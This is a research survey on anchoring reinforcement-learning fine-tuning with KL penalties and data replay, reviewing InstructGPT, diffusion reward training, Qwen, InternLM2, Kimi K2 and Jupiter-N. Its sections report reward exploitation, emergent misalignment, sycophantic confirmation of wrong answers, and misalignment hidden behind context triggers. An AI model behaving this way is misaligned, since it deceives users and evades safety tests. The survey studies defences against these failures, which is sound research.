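- The first version drew a separate noise level for each term. High noise levels mostly govern layout and motion, while low ones govern detail, so in a given step the reward could act at one level and the anchor at another. Using the same level for both raised appearance to 82.53.
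- Retraining the reward network on the model's latest videos, so that it learned to recognise new tricks, raised appearance further to 83.06.

With these additions and a second reward for long-term motion, appearance returned to 83.63 and the distance to 402. The first fix matches the game experiments' result on contexts, that an anchor works better when applied where the reward is causing damage. No run removed the data anchor, so its separate effect is unknown.

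Making the anchor stronger gave the familiar trade-off of less drift from real videos but a smaller gain in reward. In runs with one motion reward and shared noise levels, the researchers set the anchor's relative weight to 1, 10 or 100. The reward rose by 2.7, 1.9 and 0.5 points respectively, and the distance from real videos grew by 44%, 24% and 5%.

### Penalising the finished image

In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the KL-style penalty and added another that compares finished images. The usual penalty acts on the denoising steps, and it can punish a change in those steps even if the final images stay the same. One version of the new term gives each image x an additional reward:

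bonus(x) = average distance from x to the current model's other images − average distance from x to the original model's images

The first part discourages the model from making near-identical images, and the second discourages drift. Both parts use images for the same prompt, and the original model supplies as few as eight of them.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to place the right objects in the right arrangement. With the usual KL penalty alone, only one penalty strength reached the highest target score of 0.96, with a diversity of 0.174. All three versions of the new method also reached that score, with diversity between 0.193 and 0.225. The original model's diversity was 0.302, so all these methods still reduced it considerably.

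This result is only partly relevant to the choice between pretraining data and a reference model, because the added term still pulls towards a saved model on the new prompts and the researchers did not test it against DDRL. The result does suggest that part of the KL penalty's weakness in image generation comes from measuring intermediate steps. Language models don't have this problem, because the log ratios of a response's tokens add up exactly to the log ratio of the finished response.

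### Differences from language model training

The image experiments are closer to training on good example answers than to PPO-ptx. DDRL pairs each real video with its prompt and has the model generate videos for that same prompt. The data anchor and the reward act in the same contexts, unlike in PPO-ptx, so the anchor can directly counteract bad outputs. A language model version of DDRL would add a next-token loss on good responses to the training prompts, as *SLiC-HF* does with its supervised data.

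The data also differ in quality. SHIFT assumes that real videos have perfect motion, and DDRL's videos came from a selected collection. Pretraining text includes errors, insults and a lot of bad advice, so pulling a model's answers towards it would be much less desirable.

The game agents were small. In NetHack, they had at most 33 million parameters and chose among 120 actions. Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with over a billion parameters. Their robot networks showed no clear relation between size and forgetting, but the largest had only four layers of 1,024 units. In settings like these, a few hundred stored states can cover an old skill, whereas a language model's old skills span most of written language.

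The rewards also differ from those used for language models. A game score comes directly from the game, so the agents had no learned reward model to exploit, and their results are evidence about forgetting rather than exploitation. Image and video rewards do come from learned models, but the exploits involve colour, blur and oversized lettering, which people notice easily. A fluent but false answer is harder to spot, so votes like those in the DDRL study might miss similar damage in a language model.

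## Tests on truthfulness, bias and safety training

An anchor can preserve a model's flaws along with its skills. In InstructGPT, mixing in pretraining data returned scores on two bias tests almost exactly to GPT-3's, and in the smallest model it erased the entire gain in truthfulness from reward training. Pretraining text also does little to preserve safety training, which developers add after pretraining. Researchers have tried to preserve it with safe chat examples or a penalty for diverging from the safe model. Both methods can work, but they have different side effects.

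### Truthfulness in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model that imitates web text well often repeats these myths. The prompt contained six example questions with answers. A longer version began with a warning against myths and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was certain.

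The table gives the share of true answers. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of PPO's gain over GPT-3 disappeared when the researchers added pretraining data.

| Model size and prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, examples | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.297 | 106% |
| 6B, examples | 0.220 | 0.586 | 0.476 | 30% |
| 175B, examples | 0.284 | 0.755 | 0.712 | 9% |
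| 1.3B, instruction and examples | 0.335 | 0.807 | 0.322 | 103% |
| 6B, instruction and examples | 0.348 | 0.760 | 0.494 | 65% |
| 175B, instruction and examples | 0.438 | 0.944 | 0.610 | 66% |

When the prompt contained only examples, PPO-ptx lost all of plain PPO's gain in truthfulness at 1.3B but very little of it at 175B. Perhaps a large model can learn to predict web pages that contain myths without repeating the myths to users. The results with the instruction make this less convincing, because even the 175B PPO-ptx model lost two thirds of the gain. At that size, adding the instruction raised plain PPO's score from 0.755 to 0.944 but lowered PPO-ptx's from 0.712 to 0.610.

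"I have no comment" counts as a true answer, so some of these scores reflect caution more than knowledge. If answers must be both true and informative to count, the 175B scores with the instruction are 0.242 for GPT-3, 0.588 for PPO and 0.315 for PPO-ptx, so the data anchor still removed most of PPO's gain over GPT-3.

Specially trained models did this scoring. Two of the benchmark's creators pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues that these automatic scores overstated PPO's gains, and human raters found smaller improvements. The raters also scored the 1.3B PPO-ptx model slightly below GPT-3 of the same size, so the result for the smallest model doesn't depend on the automatic scores.

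### Bias and toxicity

The bias tests present two nearly identical sentences and compare the probabilities that the model gives them. In Winogender, a mechanic may be "he" in one sentence and "she" in the other. In CrowS-Pairs, the hard worker may be called Carl or Jerome. If p is the first sentence's share of the pair's total probability, the entropy in bits is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

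A model with no preference splits the probability evenly and scores 1. A split of 92% to 8% scores about 0.40, and a split of 94% to 6% about 0.33. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this over all pairs and treated higher entropy as less bias. These are the scores when the model sees the sentences with no instruction:

| Test and model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, 1.3B | 0.448 | 0.355 | 0.448 |
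| CrowS-Pairs, 6B | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.434 |
| CrowS-Pairs, 175B | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| Winogender, 1.3B | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.760 |
| Winogender, 6B | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.719 |
| Winogender, 175B | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |

PPO made the models more certain, which made them look more biased by this measure. The data anchor reversed this, returning every score to within 0.01 of GPT-3's. Entropy doesn't measure which sentence the model finds more likely, so a model that gives a high probability to a female mechanic scores the same as one that gives an equally high probability to a male mechanic. A model may also give "Carl" a higher probability just because the name is more common. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and thought the instructed models were more certain whether or not their choices were stereotypical.

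PPO-ptx no longer matches GPT-3 when an instruction precedes the sentence. With a prompt asking for a polite and unbiased completion, the 175B scores on CrowS-Pairs were 0.362 for GPT-3, 0.270 for PPO and 0.243 for PPO-ptx, and those on Winogender were 0.796, 0.527 and 0.696. A plain sentence resembles the pretraining documents used as the anchor. Adding an instruction makes the text look more like a customer's request, where the reward has more influence.

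Toxicity followed a similar pattern. The models continued 5,000 sentence openings, many of them already offensive, and an automatic service called Perspective scored the results. The 175B scores were:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, the data anchor in PPO-ptx again left toxicity close to GPT-3's at all three sizes, but plain PPO had hardly reduced it either. When instructed to be respectful, PPO-ptx was less toxic than PPO at 1.3B and 175B but more toxic at 6B. When instructed to be offensive, the 6B PPO-ptx model was also much more toxic than PPO, scoring 0.512 against 0.382.

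### Filtering the pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues warned that their method may make undesirable behaviour more likely on some tasks if the pretraining data contains it. They proposed removing toxic documents from the pretraining text replayed during fine-tuning, or adding synthetic instructions to it, but tested neither idea. They cite a 2021 experiment by Ngo and colleagues, who filtered the pretraining data itself. Ngo's team wrote harmful trigger phrases and removed documents after which a language model assigned those phrases a high probability. Models trained on the remaining text produced less harmful output but became slightly worse at predicting text.

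Such a filter would probably help more with insults than with the bias scores. A preference for one name or pronoun can come from ordinary statistics across millions of harmless documents, and removing the worst documents would leave those statistics mostly intact. Filtering is also risky, because Ouyang and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce toxicity made models worse at modelling text from under-represented groups.

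The closest later evidence concerns chat examples, where careful selection did improve the results. It comes from research on emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful answer also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Emergent misalignment is therefore a useful test of whether an anchor can protect earlier safety training.

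Forgetting seems to explain only part of the effect. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 7B Qwen2.5 chat model on secure code raised its rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.08% to 1.34%, so harmless training can weaken safety a little. Training on insecure code raised the rate to 4.01%. Training on good legal, medical and security advice left the rate below 0.4%, while bad advice raised it to between 20% and 26%. An anchor therefore has to counter this push towards bad behaviour as well as prevent forgetting.

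### Safe examples with and without a KL penalty

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the damage to medicine. The bad advice stood in for any behaviour that a developer wants in one domain only. They allowed themselves about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and compared seven ways of using such data:

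- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty towards the starting model on the examples
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations of the examples
- gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that points along the gradient for the examples
- direct preference optimization on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers
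- Safe LoRA, which restricts weight changes to directions that separate the base model from its aligned version
- O-LoRA, which learns the new task in weight directions separate from those used for the examples

Most of these methods have a strength setting. At a low setting the model learns the medical task but behaves badly elsewhere, and at a high setting it stays aligned but learns less of the task. Azarbal and colleagues plotted this trade-off for each method and found that the KL penalty and preference optimization gave the best curves. Longer training with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further. Mixing in the examples at normal weight made general alignment slightly worse, while giving them extra weight improved alignment but reduced performance on the medical task.

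The KL penalty and the mixed training used the same text, so the comparison resembles the Verilog experiment, in which a next-token loss on outside text increased forgetting. When a reader asked about the large gap, one of the researchers replied that the model had not written the example answers, so mixed training also taught it the patterns of that dataset. The examples also came from a preference dataset, and some of the preferred answers were better than their alternatives but not well aligned. The researcher agreed that a rerun with the model's own answers would be valuable. Mixing in a more diverse safety dataset worked better, so the failure may be due more to those 300 examples than to mixing in general.

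Azarbal and colleagues used a second task to test how far safe examples generalise. They trained the small model Gemma-2b-it on greatest common divisor problems. In some examples the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the answer was always right. The model became better at arithmetic but also began to confirm wrong answers, including wrong claims about capital cities and medicine. The researchers used corrections of false claims about capitals as the safe examples.

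Gradient projection gave the best result here, and the KL penalty also looked promising, but results varied widely across six runs. The model stopped agreeing with wrong common divisors only when the safe examples were also about common divisors.

Azarbal and colleagues reproduced this on a toy problem. They trained Gemma to name a colour from a point's position and a trigger word drawn from groups such as foods, animals and emotions. They then reversed the colours only for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on every other group fell to zero. Replaying a single word from another group usually restored accuracy on that word and little else. Replaying five words from a group improved accuracy across that group and sometimes in others. Accuracy recovered most slowly on words for negative emotions, the group closest in meaning to the changed one.

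### A KL penalty against ordinary chat data

Kaczér and colleagues used a KL penalty that measured divergence from the safe starting model on the harmful fine-tuning examples themselves. They compared it with adding harmless chat data at a rate of 5%, or about 270 examples for every 5,400 harmful ones.

They also tried selecting chat examples by loss. For each example, they computed the next-token loss under the safe model and under several models they had deliberately misaligned on other domains. They kept the examples with the largest relative gap, since the misaligned models predict those answers worst compared with the safe model. Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on those made the model less coherent, so they filtered refusals out. In another version, the starting model generated new answers to randomly chosen chat prompts.

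The table averages the published results for the four harmful datasets. An AI judge rated the answers, and each underlying score comes from a single run.

| Qwen2.5 model and defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| 7B, KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| 7B, random chat data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
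| 7B, selected chat data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| 7B, model's own chat answers | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| 32B, none | 30.3% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| 32B, KL penalty | 2.8% | 0.0% | 18.7% |
| 32B, random chat data | 5.2% | 7.4% | 41.2% |
| 32B, selected chat data | 4.5% | 7.7% | 40.7% |
| 32B, model's own chat answers | 5.1% | 1.8% | 42.9% |

All four defences removed most of the general misalignment. The KL penalty also kept answers coherent, but it roughly halved misalignment in the training domain. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, even though the training data here was harmful, because the penalty would also limit what a model learns from useful data. A customer who pays for fine-tuning wants the model to learn the task.

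They showed this drawback with harmless arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, such as a plus sign meaning multiplication. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training, whereas chat data did not interfere with learning. The KL penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

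A small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics gave a similar result. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without an anchor, and to 87.7% with a KL penalty at a β of 0.1. At a β of 1.0, it fell to 61.3%. Alternating reward updates with ordinary training on 20% chat data gave 93.7%. This is the same method as PPO-ptx, but with chat data instead of web pages. The test measured only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the chat data also kept the model safe under reward training.

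The main drawback of random chat data is incoherence. On the legal dataset, raising the share of random data from 5% to 20% increased the 7B model's rate of incoherent answers from 20% to 33%. Selected data and the model's own answers avoided this. Incoherence can also make a defence look safer than it is, because an answer counted as misaligned only if it was reasonably coherent.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected chat data is the best method overall. The table supports this for developers who need the model to learn unusual tasks. At 32B, however, general misalignment was lower with the KL penalty, so a developer who cares mainly about safety might prefer it.

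The two studies mixed in a similar number of safe examples but got different results. Random chat data removed almost 90% of general misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' 7B model, while the mixed-in examples had no effect in Azarbal and colleagues' study. The chat data covered a wider range of requests, which probably helped. Kaczér and colleagues also counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment, whereas Azarbal and colleagues used a threshold of 80, so their results included milder failures.

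### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Mixing in safe data may hide misalignment in some contexts rather than remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

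The trigger does not have to involve code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

This is expected if anchors act in different contexts. Safe chat data covers ordinary conversation, but the harmful data still determines the model's behavior in contexts that resemble it. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty. Applying one to the harmful examples might work better, since a KL penalty has reduced misalignment inside the training domain, but it would also block more of the intended learning.

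Two other studies tried defences that need no old data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved the model every five steps during training on insecure code. Of seven runs that became misaligned, five had an earlier checkpoint with no emergent misalignment and at least 90% of the final task performance. Early stopping takes little extra compute, though it would be wise to test those checkpoints with cues from the training data too. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised the strengthening of a few internal features that control misaligned behaviour. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

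### Safety and distance from the safe model

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, and the damage grows as the model moves further from its safety-trained version. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They then fine-tuned these models on school mathematics, varying the learning rate and training length.

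Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL divergence from the safe model grew, though larger models lost less. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token, a large divergence that adds up to 30 nats over a 100-token answer. Most training runs stayed below that level and still lost some safety, so a model can remain useful while its refusals weaken. These results don't prove that limiting KL would preserve safety, because the more aggressive runs changed many things at once. Kaczér and colleagues' experiments are better evidence because they changed the penalty directly.

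Sabbaghi and colleagues used the relationship to prepare a model before anyone fine-tunes it. Their method looks for a policy whose reward stays high even under the worst change that later training could make within a fixed KL budget. The worst nearby policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(−r/λ) and normalises, where λ depends on the budget. This is the usual KL-penalised optimum in reverse, favouring bad responses over good ones. Apart from the usual KL penalty, the training objective then becomes

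−λ · log E[ exp(−r/λ) ]

A small λ gives more weight to the worst responses, while a very large λ makes the objective close to the average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 0.7, and another earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but at λ = 0.2 it scores only about 0.45 on this objective, against 0.7 for the first. It scores lower because later training can make it earn 0 half the time by moving it only about 0.5 nats in KL divergence.

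In experiments, models trained with the robust method kept more of their refusals after later fine-tuning than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and learned the later task about as well. The clearest published numbers come from a test of mathematical skill. Two models, one trained with each method, scored 73.0% on a mathematics benchmark and were then trained on code. The ordinary model's mathematics score fell to 42.3% and the robust model's to 64.5%, while their coding scores were nearly equal.

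Replay still helped. The researchers took 5% of the safety data, had the safety-trained model write new responses, and mixed these into the later mathematics training. The robust model with this replay preserved safety best. So preparing a model in advance and anchoring it later can work together, which is useful when the original developer can't control how customers fine-tune the model.

### Which model's behaviour an anchor preserves

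Pretraining text can directly preserve only what the model learned in pretraining. The bias scores are the clearest example, because the anchor returned them to the level of the base model, which had received no human feedback.

A reference model saved after safety training can also protect refusals, but it retains everything else the later stages taught, including mistakes. The 175B InstructGPT model tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories from unnamed experts. It also gave long, hedged answers to simple questions, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect came from telling labelers to reward humility. If that model were the reference for another round of training, the KL penalty would penalise the policy for dropping these habits.

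A reference model can have faults that standard questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code. If a developer used such a model as the reference, a KL penalty would help preserve its good behaviour on ordinary prompts, but it would also help preserve the misalignment if applied on prompts with those cues.

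Replay text written by the safe model also carries over both that model's refusals and its faults. Neither Azarbal and colleagues nor Kaczér and colleagues tried raw pretraining text as a defence. Kaczér and colleagues suggest searching a large pretraining corpus for especially useful examples, which would test whether pretraining data can help protect safety training.

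## What developers report about training large models

Since InstructGPT, several developers have added a loss on pretraining text to their reinforcement learning. Their technical reports describe what they used but give little evidence of whether it worked, because a report usually covers one finished model that differs from its predecessors in dozens of ways. Of four such reports from 2023 to 2025, only one compares scores with and without the extra loss. The most recent of the four uses the name "PTX loss" for training on hand-picked examples instead of a sample of pretraining text.

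### Three reports from 2023 and 2024

Alibaba's Qwen team used PPO with a KL weight of 0.04 and added a pretraining gradient to reduce the alignment tax. According to *Qwen Technical Report*, the KL penalty was enough to counteract the tax outside code and mathematics. The pretraining gradient worked only with far more pretraining data than PPO data. Giving the gradient a large weight hindered learning from the reward model, while a small weight barely reduced the tax. The team gives no numbers for these findings.

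Code and mathematics may be more fragile because one wrong token can ruin a whole answer. If the chance of a fatal error rises from 0.1% to 0.2% per token, the share of 200-token programs that work falls from 82% to 67%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would hardly change. The team did not test this explanation.

Qwen's pretraining data also included instruction data, so a replayed sample could have given the model some practice at following instructions. Ordinary web pages offer much less of that practice.

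*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) contains the one comparison with and without a pretraining loss. The paper introduces PPO-max, a recipe meant to make PPO more stable. After PPO, its Chinese chat model did worse on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Adding pretraining data reduced the decline.

This supports InstructGPT's result on a different model, but the description of the experiment is inconsistent. The text lists the pretraining loss as part of PPO-max, while the C-Eval chart shows PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models. The chart makes sense only if its PPO-max model was trained without that loss. Zheng and colleagues do not state the loss's weight in the paper and refer readers to their code for detailed settings.

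Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical for long training runs, whereas Bai and colleagues thought they might not need one. Without enough constraint, the policy settled into fixed patterns that earned high rewards but did not please human judges. With a KL weight of 0.05, responses improved while divergence from the starting model stayed near zero. If the model in the C-Eval test stayed equally close to its starting model on chat prompts, its lower exam scores would reflect forgetting that the KL penalty did not prevent, but Zheng and colleagues don't report that model's divergence.

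The developers of InternLM2 used only about half as much pretraining data as PPO data, far less than Qwen's advice would suggest, and gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.01. *InternLM2 Technical Report* includes scores from before and after reinforcement learning for two model sizes:

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 20B before | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.8 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
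| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 51.4 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 85.2 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| FLORES (translation) | 15.5 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 16.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.8 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
| MathBench, Chinese | 43.1 | 38.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| MathBench, English | 40.1 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 48.5 |

Most scores changed little. Translation scores stayed nearly level, whereas plain PPO had lowered InstructGPT's by more than 10 points. The largest drop, 5.1 points on Chinese mathematics in the 7B model, did not recur in the 20B model.

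The pretraining loss may have helped, but the developers report no run without it. They trained for only about 400 iterations and released the checkpoints that did best on validation data. They also repaired the reward model over three rounds. When they found a new exploit, they added 20 to 100 pairs of responses that illustrated it, which was usually enough to stop the policy from using it. Removing exploits reduced the reward the policy could gain by moving far from its starting point.

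The KL weights in these reports are not comparable, because the rewards have different scales. InternLM2's developers trained their reward model to give scores between −5 and 5, while the other two teams normalised their rewards during training. The same KL weight restrains a policy less when the rewards are more spread out.

InternLM2's developers kept long documents from pretraining in both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to preserve the model's ability to handle long inputs. The documents were books and code repositories, with the code joined into texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Chat prompts are rarely that long, so a KL penalty computed on them would do little to protect this ability directly.

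### What Kimi K2 calls a PTX loss

Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The later reinforcement learning stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following, safety and creative writing. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an auxiliary "PTX loss" in this stage and cites InstructGPT for it, but Moonshot AI applied the loss to "hand-selected, high-quality samples". The developers do not say whether the samples are documents or conversations, or whether any came from the pretraining corpus.

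A term that uses hand-picked examples is still a data anchor, but it doesn't pull the policy towards the general distribution of pretraining text. The examples can include good answers to users and refusals of dangerous requests, which pretraining text mostly lacks. However, the term directly protects only what the people choosing the examples thought to include, which is not a problem with a random sample of the corpus.

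Moonshot's developers added a loss on good examples during reinforcement learning to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. They write that the loss substantially improved generalisation across domains, but they don't report its weight, the size of the dataset, or scores from training without it. Good examples can also teach a model something new, so better results would not necessarily mean that it forgot less.

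Kimi K2 comes closer than the earlier models to using data in place of a fixed reference model. For each prompt x, the previous version of the policy, π_old, writes several responses y. Training then minimises the average of

[ r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) ]²

Here r̄(x) is the average reward of the responses to that prompt, and τ controls how far the policy moves. If the policy fitted this target exactly, the odds of one response over another would be multiplied by exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. This is the same exponential tilt that a KL penalty produces, except that the starting point changes after every round.

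Suppose the reward gap Δ between two responses equals τ. One round multiplies the better response's odds by about 2.7, and ten rounds multiply them by about 22,000. With a fixed reference model and β = τ, the best policy would raise the odds by a factor of only about 2.7 in total, however many rounds were run. The τ term therefore keeps each step small but doesn't limit how far the policy can move overall. The PTX loss is the only part of the published objective that ties the policy to anything fixed.

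It is unclear whether Moonshot kept this loss in its later models. The abstracts of *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026) do not give the training objective.

### Original and synthetic replay in Jupiter-N

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a model trained on both original data and text written by its predecessor. The British company Locai Labs made Jupiter-N by fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter chat model from NVIDIA, to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and better use of a computer terminal. The company used supervised training with LoRA and no reinforcement learning, so the results are evidence about replay in general but not about PPO-ptx.

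The training mixture had three kinds of replay:

- 15,000 instruction-following conversations from Nemotron's own post-training data
- 8,200 new answers from Nemotron to chat and instruction prompts, some with written-out reasoning and some without
- about 2,000 longer pieces of reasoning by Nemotron

Together, the replay examples made up 22% of all examples but less than 10% of the listed tokens, because the terminal sessions were very long. Replay's true share of the tokens is uncertain because training used sequences of 2,048 tokens. If the program cut longer examples off at that length, the share would have been closer to 30%.

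Jupiter-N improved on the new tasks without scoring lower on the old ones that Drayson tested. With reasoning switched on, its score rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on terminal tasks and from 93.6% to 94.0% on school mathematics, and stayed at 90.2% on one instruction-following test. On a short Welsh science test, it answered 36 of 50 questions correctly, up from 27. It also completed 53.8% of harmful tasks for malicious users, down from 55.4%, though the original model complied so often that it had little safety training to lose.

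Drayson reports no 120B run without replay, and LoRA with a low learning rate may have limited forgetting by itself. Trials on a related model with 4 billion parameters give a rough comparison:

| 4B model, reasoning on | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| New data, no synthetic replay | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| New data with synthetic replay | 88.2% | 81.1% |

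Replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following but none of the loss in mathematics. This result is consistent with the content of the replay text, which came from chat and instruction prompts. But Drayson changed other settings between runs and warns against treating them as controlled experiments.

In separate trials with reasoning off, instruction following fell from 83.7% to 76.9% after the Welsh data was added, despite synthetic replay. Drayson responded by adding the original instruction data to the 120B mixture. The larger model then outperformed Nemotron on some instruction tests, but this could be due to either better retention or additional training on instruction data.

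### Why adoption is weak evidence

The four reinforcement learning projects did not develop their methods independently. All of them cite InstructGPT, and the developers of InternLM2 state that they followed its method for the pretraining loss. A team that copies a published method and gets a good model has little reason to do another large training run to find out which parts were unnecessary.

Developers can also be wrong about why scores stay stable. *Retaining by Doing* argues that reinforcement learning resists forgetting mostly because it uses on-policy data. If that holds for a given model, its developers could add an anchor it doesn't need, see little forgetting and credit the anchor.

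A developer's choice to leave out an anchor is equally weak evidence against it. The developer may have left it out because the rewards come from a reliable checker, the training is short, or the original data is unavailable. Some developers will also keep whatever setting their software library defaults to or recommends. For example, verl, a library for reinforcement learning of language models, turns its KL loss off by default, and a comment in the configuration says to turn it on for GRPO.

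Developers of several model families have combined a pretraining data term with reinforcement learning and still produced capable chat models, which shows that the term is practical. Qwen's account is more informative than adoption alone because its developers also describe settings that failed.

### Memory, computation and tuning

The main drawback of a reference model is the memory it uses. Stored at 16-bit precision, it takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB for a 7B model. The policy typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter when training with Adam, because the optimiser keeps extra numbers for every weight. PPO usually trains a value model too and stores a frozen reward model. If all four models are the same size, as in InternLM2, removing the reference model saves only about 6% of the memory for weights and optimiser data. With GRPO and a program that checks answers, only the policy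 and the reference model remain, and the saving is about 11%.

Besides the memory problem, coordinating four models makes PPO hard to scale up, as Zheng and colleagues point out. They tried an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output and needs no reference model, but changing one of its thresholds by only 10% made training fail. They recommend the KL penalty instead.

With LoRA, the KL penalty's reference model needs almost no extra memory, because the program can switch off the added weights and use the same network as the reference.

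A data term takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as a reference model, because the policy needs a forward and a backward pass on each replayed document, while the reference model needs only a forward pass on each response. A data term therefore takes less computation overall only if there is less than one replay token for every three response tokens. If InternLM2's figure of 50% refers to tokens, its pretraining loss needed about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as its reference model. Generating the responses often takes longer than either.

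In replay distillation on a fixed text, the developer can record the saved model's predictions before training starts, which avoids keeping a second model in memory. But for a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, like Nemotron's, full predictions take up about 260 kB per token of text, or 2.6 TB for 10 million tokens. Storing only the probabilities of the most likely tokens would save most of that space but lose some accuracy.

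The data term also adds settings to tune. The developer has to choose its weight, the amount of text and the text itself, and Qwen's experience suggests that the term is of little use if its weight is too high or too low. The KL weight still matters when pretraining data is added, since Ouyang and colleagues had to tune it too.

### Who has the original data

Anyone who can fine-tune a model's weights can use the original weights as the reference model, but companies commonly release weights without the pretraining data. Likely reasons include copyright claims, personal information in web pages and the commercial value of a good data mixture.

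A description of a model's pretraining data is not enough to reconstruct the data. Alibaba's developers report training Qwen on up to 3 trillion tokens from sources including web documents, encyclopedias, books and code. They also filtered the text with several models and repeated material from selected sources, so an outsider who collected the same kinds of documents would probably get the proportions wrong.

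An anchor needs only a sample of the pretraining corpus, so the size of the corpus is less of an obstacle than it seems. InstructGPT used about two million documents, so a company could help outside developers a great deal by publishing a few billion randomly chosen tokens. Without such a sample, developers can use text the model generates, which worked about as well as real pretraining text in Marek and colleagues' small-scale experiments.

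An outside developer who starts from a finished chat model may find its post-training data more useful than pretraining text. NVIDIA had published both for Nemotron, and Drayson chose to replay the post-training data.
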